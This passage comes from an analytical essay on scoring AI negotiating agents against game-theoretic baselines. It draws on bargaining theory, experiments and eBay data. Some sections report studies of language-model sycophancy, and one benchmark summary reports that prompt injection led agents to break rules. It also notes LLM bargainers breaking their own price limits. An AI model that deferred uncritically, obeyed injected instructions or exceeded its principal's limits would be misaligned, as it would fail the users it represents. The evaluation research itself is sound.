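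In this equilibrium, a seller with a cost of 20 is right to ask for 30 instead of 50 when the buyer says he isn't keen. An evaluator who uses an equilibrium baseline therefore can't treat every concession to cheap talk as capitulation. But as Farrell and Rabin point out, there is always another equilibrium in which the listener ignores cheap talk, so the evaluator again has to decide which equilibrium the parties were playing. Farrell and Rabin think it implausible that listeners would ignore all such talk when the parties share a language and have no reason to lie. People usually start from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

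A similar trade-off between price and the chance of a sale appears in real listings. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, examined millions of online negotiations and found that items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8–12% lower than other items, but were 15–25% more likely to sell. Any seller can type a round price as easily as a precise one, but sellers who care more about the price have a reason to avoid round numbers, since they attract lower offers. A round price can therefore signal that the seller is willing to accept less.

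What a statement is about matters too. In one of Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser's examples, a dealer has one car, which cost her 30, and the buyer doesn't yet know whether it is red or blue. Half of all buyers are enthusiasts, who would pay 48 for a car in their favourite colour and 46 for the other. The rest are thrifty and would pay 40 for their favourite colour and nothing for the other. If nobody says anything, the dealer's best price is 46. If the buyer first names his favourite colour and it matches the car, her best price is 40, because she can sell to thrifty buyers as well.

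Her average profit rises from 8 to 9, and the buyer's average gain rises from 0.5 to 2. The buyer can't gain by lying, because he doesn't know which colour she has. Her concession of 6 responds to words alone, and it is correct in equilibrium. A seller can therefore be right to respond to what a buyer says he wants, even where she should ignore what he says he can pay.

Free-form messages also seem to help people reach deals. In *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) studied a change that eBay Germany made in May 2016, when it let desktop users, but not mobile users, attach messages to their offers. The messages reduced failed negotiations by 14% among the bargainers who used them. The effect grew over four weeks, while repeat sellers' messages became more alike. Most theory predicts that talk between rational bargainers is useless or harmful,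 so the result counts against a baseline in which words never matter. It doesn't show that sellers were right to believe buyers who claimed to have a low limit.

### When insistence costs something

Talk becomes more informative if sending a message lowers some types' payoffs more than others'. In the model of conflict between groups in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), messages that don't directly affect payoffs carry no information because every type wants the same response. Messages become partly informative if sending them lowers payoffs by even an arbitrarily small amount that differs between types.

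In a price negotiation, a party who refuses an offer usually loses time. Suppose the buyer in the two-round game refuses 75 and says that he can't pay more than 50. In equilibrium only low-value buyers refuse 75, so the refusal alone justifies the seller's cut to 50, and the buyer's claim gives her no further information.

The same refusal is weaker evidence of a low value when the buyer loses little by waiting. With a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.5, waiting for a price of 50 is worth 45 to a high-value buyer, while accepting 75 is worth only 25, so he can't always accept 75 in equilibrium. He refuses often enough that, after a refusal, the seller thinks he is equally likely to have a high or a low value, and second quotes of 50 and 100 then earn her the same. A refusal from a fast software agent may therefore be weak evidence unless there is a deadline or a limit on the number of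 rounds.

Delay also does no harm to a buyer who has no gain to lose. If the seller opens at 100, a high-value buyer gives up nothing by refusing, however long he then has to wait. To judge whether insistence was credible, an evaluator should therefore look at what the buyer turned down as well as how long he held out.

Long arguments can even be evidence that the buyer has a higher value. *Dynamic Bargaining with Transaction Costs* (Cramton, 1991) analyses a buyer who has a private value and pays to keep bargaining, on top of the cost of delay. The parties trade at once, trade after a delay or break off immediately, depending on these costs and the gains from trade. A buyer with almost nothing to gain has little reason to pay for another round, so a buyer who stays to insist on a low price probably has something to gain from a deal.

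### Tests that compare deference with Bayes' rule

Researchers who study sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree too readily with its user, face a similar problem. A user's opinion can be evidence, so a model that changes its answer to match may be responding to that evidence or agreeing regardless of it.

One solution is to tell the model how reliable the evidence is. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models for the latitudes of cities, then gave them advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy. Bayes' rule determines how far the first model's confidence should move. The confidence of Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, moved about 2.6 times as far as it should have when the advice contradicted its answer, but only about 1.1 times as far when the advice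 agreed.

An overreaction of that size could lead a seller to concede when she should refuse. Suppose 60% of high-value buyers and 80% of low-value buyers claim a limit of 50. The claim should lower the seller's estimate of the chance that the buyer has a high value from 60% to 53%, and she should still ask for 100. If her estimate fell 2.6 times as far, to about 42%, she would cut the price to 50.

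The same experiment also found the opposite bias. When Gemma could see its earlier answer, it changed that answer 13% of the time, compared with 33% when the answer was hidden. Negotiating agents usually see their own earlier offers, so they may hold out too long as well as give in too easily.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) ask a model for its initial probability of an outcome and for how likely the evidence would be if that outcome did or didn't occur. From these answers they calculate what the model should conclude and compare that with what it does conclude, so they don't need to know how reliable the evidence really is. They also check whether the model's estimate shifts more when the user holds an opinion than when a third party does. It did in every model for which they report this comparison.

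This method would detect a seller who concedes when her own stated beliefs imply she should hold, but not one who is gullible. If a seller wrongly thinks only 20% of high-value buyers bluff, her concession is consistent with her beliefs but still costs her money against a strategic buyer. The third-party comparison also needs adjusting for negotiation. A neutral appraiser who says the buyer can't pay more than 50 has less reason to lie than the buyer does, so the seller should respond less to the same claim from the buyer.

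Atwell and colleagues found that sycophancy sometimes brought models closer to the Bayesian answer, when a model had reacted too little to the evidence and the user's opinion pushed it further in the right direction. Similarly, a seller who underrates the evidence that a buyer is poor can still reach the right price only because she dislikes saying no. Her regret would be zero in that negotiation, and her fault would appear only with a buyer whose insistence was not evidence of what he could pay.

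A third approach is to use only prompts that contain no substantial new evidence. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) does this to measure how far the support a model expresses for a claim follows the user's attitude. On conversational prompts, the answers of current flagship models shifted by roughly 0% to 28% of the shift in the user's stance. This works for questions about the world, where the user seldom knows something the model doesn't. It can't be applied directly to a buyer's claims about his limit, because only he knows it and his claim may be the best evidence available.

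In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that an update should be judged by the support available at the time, even if the new answer turns out to be wrong. They found that models adopt false claims from other sources as well as from users, and that it makes little difference whether the user will see the answer. An AI negotiator may therefore also adopt false claims from its counterpart, whom it has no reason to please.

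### How each baseline can mislead

An evaluator who uses the equilibrium baseline may label a sound concession sycophantic. Suppose buyers do follow the 20% and 80% pattern, and the seller cuts her price to 50 after hearing the words. She earns 50 instead of the 27 she would have earned by holding her price, but the cut is a mistake under a baseline that assumes strategic buyers.

Training an agent to avoid such "mistakes" could make it worse at using evidence. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position on 21% of questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on 78%. Opus's lower rate is not clearly better, because it also adopted the position of a source described as trustworthy on only 27% of questions, compared with 98% for Sonnet. On half of the questions, the model had initially been wrong and the user or source suggested the correct answer. Instructions not to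 defer to the user also made the models less responsive to the other sources.

A real capitulation can pass the best-response test if the evaluator overestimates the buyer's honesty, because a seller who gives in to every bluff will then appear to be updating correctly. In the example, giving in to every bluff costs her 10 per negotiation on average, since she earns 50 instead of 60. Ignoring honest buyers also costs her 10, since she earns 60 instead of 70, so neither mistake is the safer default here.

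*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) looks for capitulation by checking what negotiators get in return for a concession. Language models that knew what the other side wanted often moved towards it, but their own gain on those turns was typically near zero or negative. That is good evidence of capitulation in a deal with several issues, where giving way on one should bring a gain on another. The same result can't establish capitulation when only the price is at stake, because every price cut reduces what the seller gains from a sale, and the only return is a better chance of selling.

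A cleaner test keeps the counterpart's offers the same and changes only the wording. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) did this with agents bargaining on behalf of users. Urgent language raised the rate at which agents broke the benchmark's rules by only 1 point, which could be chance, and appeals to authority didn't change it. Injection, wording meant to slip the agent new instructions, raised it by 16 points. Injection also lowered the rate of faithful success, one of the benchmark's main measures, by 12 points, compared with 7 for lowball offers and 9 for stonewalling.

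An agent is right to ignore the wording in this design because it reveals nothing about the counterpart's planned concessions. Ignoring it is a mistake in Zhang and colleagues' simulator, where the wording does carry information. An agent that always responds to firm language in the same way could therefore do well on one benchmark and badly on the other.

Best-response scoring can also reward the exploitation of weak counterparts. Against the myopic buyer, only the plan of asking 100 and then 50 has zero regret. It earns the seller 15 more than asking 75 and then 50 but creates no additional trade. The extra 15 comes entirely from high-value buyers who don't realise that the price is about to fall. A company may want its agent to bargain this way, but an evaluator who calls the plan ideal should say that it depends on the buyer's lack of foresight, since it earns only 25 once buyers foresee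 the cut.

An evaluator who uses the equilibrium baseline risks penalising an agent for adapting. Suppose a seller knows from earlier dealings that a buyer is stubborn, so she asks for 50 at once. Her opening is 25 below the equilibrium price, so an evaluator who measures only distance from equilibrium would conclude that she conceded too much. But she earns 50, while the equilibrium plan would have earned 25 from the same buyer. Her regret is therefore −25, which means she beat the baseline.

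## Must a rational negotiator expect equilibrium play?

The seller who asks a stubborn buyer for 50 beats the equilibrium baseline because she knows how he behaves. A seller who has never met the buyer lacks that knowledge, and theorists disagree about whether she must expect equilibrium play to be rational. They debated this most directly in *Management Science* in 1982 and 1983.

### The dispute in Management Science

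Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, treated a probability as a person's degree of belief. On this view, a player needs only a probability for each move the others might make, and should then maximise her expected payoff. As Levi (1998) summarises their argument in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, no rule of Bayesian rationality dictates how she arrives at those probabilities. Whether the other players are rational, and whether they think she is, are empirical questions, and she should use all the evidence she has about how they behave. Even if every player does this, they may not end up in a Nash equilibrium.

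In the two-round game, a seller who is confident that buyers are stubborn or myopic should therefore play her best response to such buyers without considering what an equilibrium buyer would do. Kadane and Larkey add in the same paper that some standard distinctions, such as the one between two-person games and larger ones, matter less on this view. The distinction between single and repeated play matters more, presumably because repetition provides evidence.

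John Harsanyi, who had developed much of the theory of games with private information, replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that solution concepts such as equilibrium are meant to describe rational play when all players expect each other to act rationally. Rejecting them, he argued, means "throwing away an important piece of information", namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He added that the theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they don't expect complete rationality.

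Kadane and Larkey are right that a buyer's rationality is a matter of fact, and a seller who ignored good evidence that her buyer was stubborn would lose money. But she needs a basis for her probabilities, and her records may not cover the price she is considering. Suppose they cover only buyers who received opening quotes of 60 or less, and those who valued the item at 100 always accepted. If she extended that pattern to a quote of 100, she would be badly wrong about buyers who expect a price cut. She can work out from the buyer's interests that he may start refusing above 75, where she has no data. This reasoning supports Harsanyi's second point and doesn't require her to believe that the buyer is fully rational.

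Kadane and Larkey replied briefly, Harsanyi answered them in the same issue, and three notes by other researchers followed in 1983. Alvin Roth's *Note—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* added experimental results to the debate. Michael Rothkopf's *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior* focused on bidding and proposed a middle course, in which competitors respond partly to rational analysis and partly to other influences. *Note—On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann* called the two approaches "virtually first cousins" but said managers should pay attention to the differences.

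Kadane and Larkey returned to the subject in *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* (1983), arguing that researchers often confuse how people behave with how they should behave, and that this harms both predictions and prescriptions. For example, the equilibrium opening of 75 can be a forecast of what sellers will ask or a recommendation of what they should ask. If most sellers ask for 90, the forecast is wrong, but the recommendation may still be right, depending on how buyers respond to 90.

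Some Bayesians thought Harsanyi conceded too little to them. Spohn (1982), in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*, called his work "still more game theoretic than decision theoretic in spirit".

### What mutual rationality rules out

We can test Harsanyi's main claim by applying his piece of information to the two-round game without assuming equilibrium. In round two, a rational seller never asks for less than 50, because any remaining buyer would pay that. A buyer who values the item at 100 therefore can't gain more than 25 by waiting. If he is rational and knows that she is, he accepts any price below 75. A seller who knows this can ask for just under 75, then 50, and count on earning almost 55. Asking for 50 at once is a mistake because it earns less. The stubborn buyer, who would refuse 60 even if he valued the item at 100, can't be both rational and aware that the seller is rational.

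The argument does not extend to prices above 75. A high-value buyer who hears a price of 90 gains 10 by accepting, so he accepts if he thinks a cut to 50 is less than 40% likely. He could reasonably think this, because a rational seller would hold out for 100 if she believed that most high-value buyers had refused. He could also reasonably expect a cut, because she would make one if she believed that most had accepted. Both replies are therefore rational, so the seller can rationally open anywhere from 75 to 100. After a refusal of 90, she can rationally ask for either 50 or 100.

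Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce introduced the general version of this reasoning, rationalizability, in separate papers in 1984. The method first deletes every strategy that is not a best response to any belief about the other party. It then deletes every strategy that is not a best response to any belief about the other party's remaining strategies, and repeats this step until no more can be deleted. Strategies in a Nash equilibrium always survive because each is a best response to others that also survive, so rationalizability is never stricter than equilibrium and is usually weaker.

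A rational negotiator sometimes has reason to expect equilibrium play. If both parties in the camera sale know each other's limits and patience, and the number of rounds is fixed, working back from the last round leaves only one price. But for this reasoning to hold, each party must keep believing the other is rational, even after an offer that no rational party would have made.

When the parties' expectations don't match, rational parties can do badly. Suppose the seller opens at 100, expecting high-value buyers to accept, but they refuse because they expect a price cut. She wrongly concludes that the buyer's value is 50 and cuts her price to 50. Everyone is rational and believes the others are, but she earns 25 on average, less than half of what she could have been sure of earning.

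### What equilibrium needs besides rationality

That seller was mistaken about what the buyer expected her to do. Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed in 1995 that two players' expectations about each other form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what probabilities the other assigns to her moves. With three or more players, the result requires stronger conditions, including that the players' beliefs come from the same initial probabilities.

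Nash's demand game shows why the third condition matters. Suppose the camera seller demands 42 of the 60 because she expects the buyer to demand 18, while he demands 42 because he expects her to demand 18. Both are rational, but they lose the deal because their demands total more than 60. If she had known what he expected and that he was rational, she would have known that he would demand 42, not 18.

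Harsanyi's information therefore helps, but it isn't enough to establish equilibrium. The parties also need to know each other's expectations, which they can't learn from rationality alone but might learn from custom, published prices or earlier dealings. An evaluator who scores a negotiation between strangers against one equilibrium assumes that they had a source like these.

In *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games*, Nau (2011) lists the assumptions theorists usually make to derive an equilibrium, including commonly known payoffs and shared initial probabilities, and notes that all are open to question. He proposes a weaker test. Each player's payoffs imply that she would accept certain small bets on what the others will do. The players are rational as a group if an outsider can't combine those bets into a riskless profit.

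This test leads to correlated equilibrium, in which the parties' moves may depend on a shared signal. For example, the camera buyer and seller could toss a coin to decide who demands 42 and who demands 18. Neither would gain by departing from the result, and each would expect 30. If they randomised independently between the same two demands, as in the equilibrium described earlier, each would expect only 18. Parties who trade often can get the same effect by taking turns at the better price. An evaluator who saw only one of those sales might mistake the seller's demand of 18 for weakness.

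### Learning to play an equilibrium

Parties who deal with each other repeatedly might learn each other's expectations from experience. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that this happens under a condition they called a grain of truth. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes players who each start with probabilities over the other's possible policies, update them by Bayes' rule and play a best response. If each player's initial beliefs give some positive probability to the other's actual policy, which is the grain of truth, their predictions become accurate and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

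Suppose a seller initially gives the buyer's actual policy a probability of 1%. She then assigns any sequence of his moves at least a hundredth of its true probability. Each round of poor prediction tends to shrink the ratio of her probability to the true one. Since that ratio can't fall below a hundredth, her predictions must eventually improve.

The condition is easy to meet if the buyer follows a simple fixed rule, but much harder if he is learning too. He then starts from his own list of possible sellers, updates it and responds, so the seller's list has to include a policy that depends on his list. His list must in turn include a policy that depends on hers. John Nachbar proved in 1997 that these requirements can conflict. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, describes Nachbar's result as a contradiction between keeping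 a grain of truth and responding perfectly after every possible history.

Matching pennies illustrates the difficulty. Two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. If each player chose a definite move and correctly predicted the other's, the loser would change his move, and the winner's prediction would then be wrong.

Researchers have found two ways around the problem. Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of policies that includes every computable policy and the best responses to beliefs about the class itself. A Bayesian negotiator can therefore expect, without contradiction, to meet others like herself. However, a computer can only approximate these policies, with no way to tell how close the approximation is. The other way, which Kang credits to Thomas Norman, is to require accurate predictions and good responses only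 along the course that play takes. This still fails in some games where being predictable is a disadvantage, but Nash's demand game isn't one of them. A seller who predictably demands 40 does well, because the buyer's best response is to demand the remaining 20.

Kang applies Norman's approach to language models. The agents in his proof draw one guess about the opponent's strategy, with likelier guesses drawn more often, and respond to that guess instead of calculating an exact best response. He proves that their play eventually comes close to an equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game if they have a grain of truth and can see each other's actions. Agents that only predict the next move and respond to it are guaranteed to approach an equilibrium of the single round, but should generally fail to sustain equilibria that depend on future rewards. Simulations of five repeated games with Qwen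 3.5-27B, a small open model, agreed with these predictions. Both players in each game used the same model and decision rule, which probably made a grain of truth easier to achieve than it would be for rival companies' agents.

These results offer little support for equilibrium baselines in one-off negotiations, which are too short for such learning. They apply better to a retailer's agent and a supplier's agent that bargain every week. Even then, play approaches an equilibrium of the whole relationship. A buyer who values the item at 100 might refuse a price of 75 this week to get lower prices later. An evaluator who scored each week as a separate two-round game would count that refusal as a mistake.

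### Advice to one side

Raiffa avoided the question of what rational parties should expect of each other by advising one negotiator based on how the other really behaves. In *Negotiation Analysis Supplement* (2003), he explains that this approach assumes the others "are not privy to that advice". One chapter of his book gives separate advice for dealing with a simple cooperator, an aggressive claimer and a disputatious adversary.

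Advice on when to concede needs research into how people negotiate. Experiments reviewed by Tsay and Bazerman show that negotiators devalue a concession because their opponent made it. Negotiators can also be overconfident. In one MBA class, 68% of the students predicted that they would finish in the top quarter. Equilibrium models usually leave out both tendencies, but an adviser could use them to plan when to concede.

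David Lax and James Sebenius developed the approach in *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986). In *Negotiation Analysis*, Sebenius explains that these analysts judge a tactic by how it changes the probabilities they assign to possible outcomes. They don't assume that both sides know all the elements of the game, and they pay particular attention to gains that both parties have missed. In a later chapter, Sebenius includes moves made away from the table, which change the negotiation itself.

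Game theorists object that advice of this kind fails once the other side gets advice too. Suppose an adviser finds that buyers are myopic and sellers act on it, and then someone starts advising buyers:

| Who gets advice | Advice | Seller's average payoff | Buyer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Ask for 100, then 50 | 70 | 0 |
| Buyer | Refuse anything above 75 and wait for 50 | 25 | 15 |
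| Seller | Ask for 75, then 50 | 55 | 15 |

At this point, neither side can do better by changing its plan. Unlike the seller's original plan, the equilibrium plan still works when buyers know about it.

However, successive rounds of advice don't always converge. Advising high-value buyers always to accept the opening price of 80 from the earlier equilibrium calculation, or always to refuse it, changes the seller's best second price, which makes the advice wrong.

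Defenders of Raiffa's approach can reply that a description of the other side should include whether it has had advice. Suppose a fraction s of buyers foresee the cut and the rest are myopic. Asking for 100 and then 50 earns 70 − 45s on average, while asking for 75 and then 50 earns 55 from either kind of buyer. The first plan is better if fewer than a third of buyers foresee the cut. If only a tenth foresee it, an adviser who recommends the second, equilibrium plan costs her client an average of 10.5 per negotiation.

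Adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua and colleagues introduced in 2009, makes this kind of description more systematic. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) describes how an analyst solves the problem from the opponent's side, using subjective probabilities for whatever she doesn't know about his goals, resources and beliefs. This gives her a probability for each of his actions, and she then chooses her best response. According to *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019), the method aims to solve the problem for only one player and, unlike Harsanyi's theory, doesn't require the players to share these probabilities or know each other's.

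In the two-round game, suppose the seller thinks that high-value buyers estimate the chance of a cut to 50 at anywhere from 0 to 40%, with every figure equally likely. All of them would then accept 90, and above that price she would lose more from missed sales than she gained from the higher price. Her best plan is to ask for 90 and then 50, for expected earnings of 64. Her opening price lies between the best price against a myopic buyer and the equilibrium price. The plan is compatible with everyone being rational, but it depends on buyers underestimating the chance of a cut that she is certain to make.

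The reply to the game theorists is strongest when advice is private, because one person selling a camera won't change how buyers in general behave. A firm that supplies the same negotiating agent to thousands of sellers may change buyers' behavior, and its estimate of how many buyers foresee a price cut could be out of date soon after the agent's release.

### From advice to grading

A grader judges someone else's decision after the negotiation and has to choose whose beliefs to judge it against. An adviser works from her own beliefs beforehand, and a forecaster can check his predictions against the outcome. The table lists a belief that would justify each of four plans in the two-round game.

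| Seller's plan | Belief about high-value buyers that justifies it | Compatible with mutual rationality? | Regret against the equilibrium buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at once | They refuse any higher price in round one | No | 5 |
| 75, then 50 | They expect a cut to 50 | Yes | 0 |
| 90, then 50 | They think a cut less than 40% likely | Yes | 17 |
| 100, then 50 | They are sure there will be no cut | Yes | 15 |

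On Kadane and Larkey's view, a grader can't fault any of these plans if the seller held the belief beside it. He can fault her only for ignoring evidence or for failing to maximise her payoff given what she believed. This standard is hard to apply to an AI agent because its beliefs may be unclear. Kang cites research that found systematic mismatches between the probabilities language models state and the decisions they make, so a grader can't simply ask the agent what it believed.

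Harsanyi's argument lets the grader criticise the beliefs too, if the parties had reason to think each other rational. This argument is enough to reject the first plan. To reject the last two, the grader also needs grounds to say the seller should have known what buyers expected of her. The argument doesn't apply to a buyer she knows to be stubborn.

A grader who follows Raiffa uses accurate beliefs about how such counterparts behave, limited to what the seller could have found out. Raiffa also suggests a way to grade students without computing an ideal. Many pairs negotiate the same case, and each student compares her result with those of others in the same role, as in duplicate bridge, where different players receive the same cards. This adjusts for an unfavourable role, but a student can come first in a class that negotiates badly.

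Rankings of this kind also depend on who takes part. *Skill in Games* (1997), by Larkey, Kadane and two colleagues, criticises game theory for concentrating on players of equal skill, and reports simulated tournaments between very different strategies for a simplified form of stud poker. In the two-round game, the ranking of two sellers can depend on how many buyers foresee a price cut.

Raiffa's other ideal is full, open, truthful exchange, in which both parties reveal everything. He says he was surprised by how often people making real deals come close to it. A grader can use this ideal to measure how much of the possible gain two negotiators achieved together. The grader can't use it to judge whether either of them conceded too much, because two camera traders who reveal their limits of 200 and 260 still have to agree on a price.

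## Do real counterparts bargain as equilibrium predicts?

The best-response and equilibrium baselines can lead to different verdicts only if counterparts depart from equilibrium. If the buyer plays his equilibrium strategy, the seller cannot expect to earn more than her own equilibrium policy gives her, so both baselines have the same expected payoff. In the two-round game that payoff is 55, which she gets by asking for 75 and then 50.

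A small departure from equilibrium behavior can make the seller's best response differ from the equilibrium offer. At a price of 75, a buyer who values the item at 100 gains 25, while the seller gains 75. Suppose some of these buyers resent that split, refuse, and buy at 50 in the next round. If more than a sixth of the buyers who value the item at 100 do this, the seller earns more by opening at 50 than at 75. Experiments suggest that this kind of resentment is common.

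### Ultimatum games

In an ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder either accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so in equilibrium the proposer offers the smallest amount she can.

People don't bargain as equilibrium predicts. In the first ultimatum game experiment (Güth and colleagues, 1982), proposers offered 36.7% of the money on average, and one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that the average offer was 40.4% and that responders rejected 16.2% of offers.

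Proposers may be generous or may fear rejection. To find the offer that maximises income, we multiply the share the proposer keeps by the chance that the responder accepts. According to *Social preferences across different populations*, most responders reject offers of 20% or less, so an offer of 20% earns the proposer less than 40% of the money on average. An equal split earns her 50% if responders always accept it. An offer of 40% earns her more than that only if more than 83% of responders accept, and an offer of 30% only if more than 71% do.

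The averages that Oosterbeek and colleagues report put a typical proposer very close to this break-even point. She kept 59.6% of the money about 84% of the time, for an average of about 50%. This estimate is rough because it treats every offer as average. Alvin Roth and three colleagues ran the game in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo, in a study published in 1991. The most common offers, between 40% and 50%, came close to maximising proposers' income, given how often local responders refused. So a proposer who offers 45% has conceded far more than the equilibrium baseline, but little or no more than the best-response baseline.

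An evaluator can fix the equilibrium baseline by including a dislike of unfair offers in the responder's payoffs. A proposer who doesn't know how strong that dislike is then has the same problem as a seller who doesn't know the buyer's limit, and her equilibrium offer can be well above the minimum. But to calculate that offer, the evaluator has to know how common each degree of dislike is. The obvious way to find out is to record which offers people refuse, and the best-response baseline requires the same records.

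Records of how one group bargains may not describe another. Average offers ranged from 26% among 21 participants in Peru, who were dividing $160, to 51% among 11 participants in Japan, who were dividing $50. With samples this small, chance may explain part of the gap. Across all the studies, Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders behaved differently in different regions but proposers did not. Responders also rejected fewer offers when more money was at stake.

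Responders were also less willing to accept in some experiments where they named their lowest acceptable offer in advance instead of replying to an actual one. An evaluator who collects acceptance rates by questionnaire may therefore overestimate how tough the agent's counterparts will be.

### Shrinking pies

An ultimatum game has no delay, so it can't test what equilibrium models predict about patience. Experimenters add delay by shrinking the sum after each refusal. In 1985 Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton had pairs of players divide 100 pence. If the second player refused the first offer, he made the next one, but only 25 pence remained. He could expect to get nearly all of that, so the first player should have offered him about 25 and kept 75.

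The most common opening demand was instead an even split. The experimenters then asked people who had been second players to make the opening demand in a new game, and the most common demand rose to about 75. Many of them had apparently learned how weak the second player's position was by playing it once.

Later experiments gave the theory less support. Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth (1989) varied the number of rounds and gave the two players different discount factors. Responders refused about one first offer in six, and in roughly four fifths of those cases they then asked for less money than they had turned down. For example, a responder might refuse 30 out of 100 and then demand 24 of the remaining 40, giving up 6 to get the larger share. A proposer who calculated the responder's limit from the responder's discount factor alone would expect him to accept the 30.

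Players also diverged significantly from the theoretical prediction in *Ultimatum Concession Bargaining*, where they could concede gradually over three or five attempts to reach a deal. The proposer could raise her offer, and the responder could lower the least he would accept.

### Twenty-five million eBay negotiations

Laboratory stakes are usually small, but in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018) studied people trading their own goods on eBay's Best Offer platform. A seller lists an item at a fixed price and invites offers. Buyer and seller then take turns making up to three offers each, and each offer expires after 48 hours. These rules are close to those of Rubinstein's alternating-offers game. The records cover 25.4 million negotiations over items listed between mid-2012 and mid-2013.

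Sellers accepted 33% of first offers, declined 40% and countered the remaining 27%. Overall, 45% of negotiations ended in a deal, and the average bargained price was 73% of the list price.

Rubinstein's model with full information predicts an immediate deal, which happened in about a third of cases. Private information can explain many of the delays and failures. Some effects also go in the direction the theory predicts. Backus and colleagues treated buyers who later chose the slowest shipping as patient. These buyers paid less than others for used goods, by about 7% of the item's usual fixed price, but there was no clear difference for new goods.

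The sequence of offers fits the equilibrium prediction less well. In negotiations where the seller accepted the buyer's second offer, the average list price was about $120 and the average first offer about $75. On average, the seller then came down by about $13 and the buyer went up by about $12. Where the seller refused the second offer, she had come down by less than $6 on average, although the buyer had gone up by more than $14. These items were more expensive, with an average list price of about $200, so the sellers' concessions were even smaller in proportion to the price.

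Backus and colleagues at first considered the falling asks and rising bids consistent with models in which the keenest traders settle first, but the abstract of the later journal version of *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* lists gradual, reciprocal concession among the patterns that existing models can't explain. If buyers concede because the seller has conceded, a seller's price cut has a benefit that an equilibrium baseline built on those models leaves out.

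Recipients were also 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to accept offers halfway between the two most recent offers than the size of the concession would suggest. Suppose an item is listed at $100 and the buyer offers $60. By these estimates, he is about 5 points more likely to accept a counteroffer of $80 than one of $79, although $79 is better for him. A best-response baseline built from these records would therefore count it as a mistake for the seller to counter at $79 instead of $80. That is correct only if the midpoint itself causes the difference. Sellers chose their own counteroffers, so those who split the difference may have differed from the rest in other ways.

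In *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, Keniston, Larsen and colleagues found a preference for the midpoint in seven settings, including used-car sales, injury claims, housing and international tariffs. This preference doesn't refute equilibrium play, because they also show that it can arise in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium when both parties have private information. Bargaining games with private information have so many equilibria that a regularity in the data may well fit one of them. The ultimatum game is a cleaner test because its equilibrium predictions vary little if players care only about money.

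Buyers also differed from one another. For used goods, the buyer's identity explained about 46% of the variation in price, after a correction for the large number of buyers, while the product's identity explained 32%. Using the same records, Send and Serena (2021) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Stubborn Bargaining* that sellers who had repeated an asking price before were more likely to do so again. An evaluator who has a counterpart's history can therefore predict that counterpart's behavior better than by using the market average.

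Records of human bargaining may still be a poor guide to how software will bargain. Sellers of cheap items tended to accept the first offer, while negotiations over expensive items involved more exchanges. Backus and colleagues infer that each offer takes a fixed amount of effort, which is worthwhile only when enough money is at stake. A software agent can make another offer with almost no effort, so it may keep haggling in cases where people would settle immediately.

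### Language models as counterparts

An early test with language models appeared to support the equilibrium prediction. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an early Google model, bargain over the price of an item. In the full-information version, both knew the seller's limit, which was $1,000, and the buyer's, which was between $1,000 and $2,900. Under Rubinstein's formula, the seller's share of the surplus depends on the parties' patience but not on the size of the surplus.

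The seller's share was indeed roughly constant once the buyer's limit reached $2,000. It averaged 78% when the prompts described both agents as busy and keen to close quickly, and 63% when both were instructed to be patient. The direction of this change fits the theory, because the party who makes the first offer gains more when delay causes larger losses.

The match in levels is much weaker evidence. The agents never received a discount factor. Deng and colleagues calculated one from the final prices, using the formula for two equally patient parties:

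seller's share = 1 / (1 + d)

This gives a discount factor d of 0.28 for the busy agents and 0.59 for the patient ones. Any constant share between a half and the whole surplus would fit some value of d, even if the agents were following a rule of thumb such as "settle about three quarters of the way up". A stricter test would state the discount factors in the prompts, so that the formula predicted a price in advance.

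When neither agent knew the other's limit, they closed about 92% of the deals worth making, and the average price was close to an even split. In one published example, a seller with a limit of $1,000 opened at $2,000 and came down to $1,500, then $1,200, then $1,100. The agents also agreed on a price in about 5% of cases where the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so at least one of them must have broken its own limit, which an equilibrium counterpart would never do.

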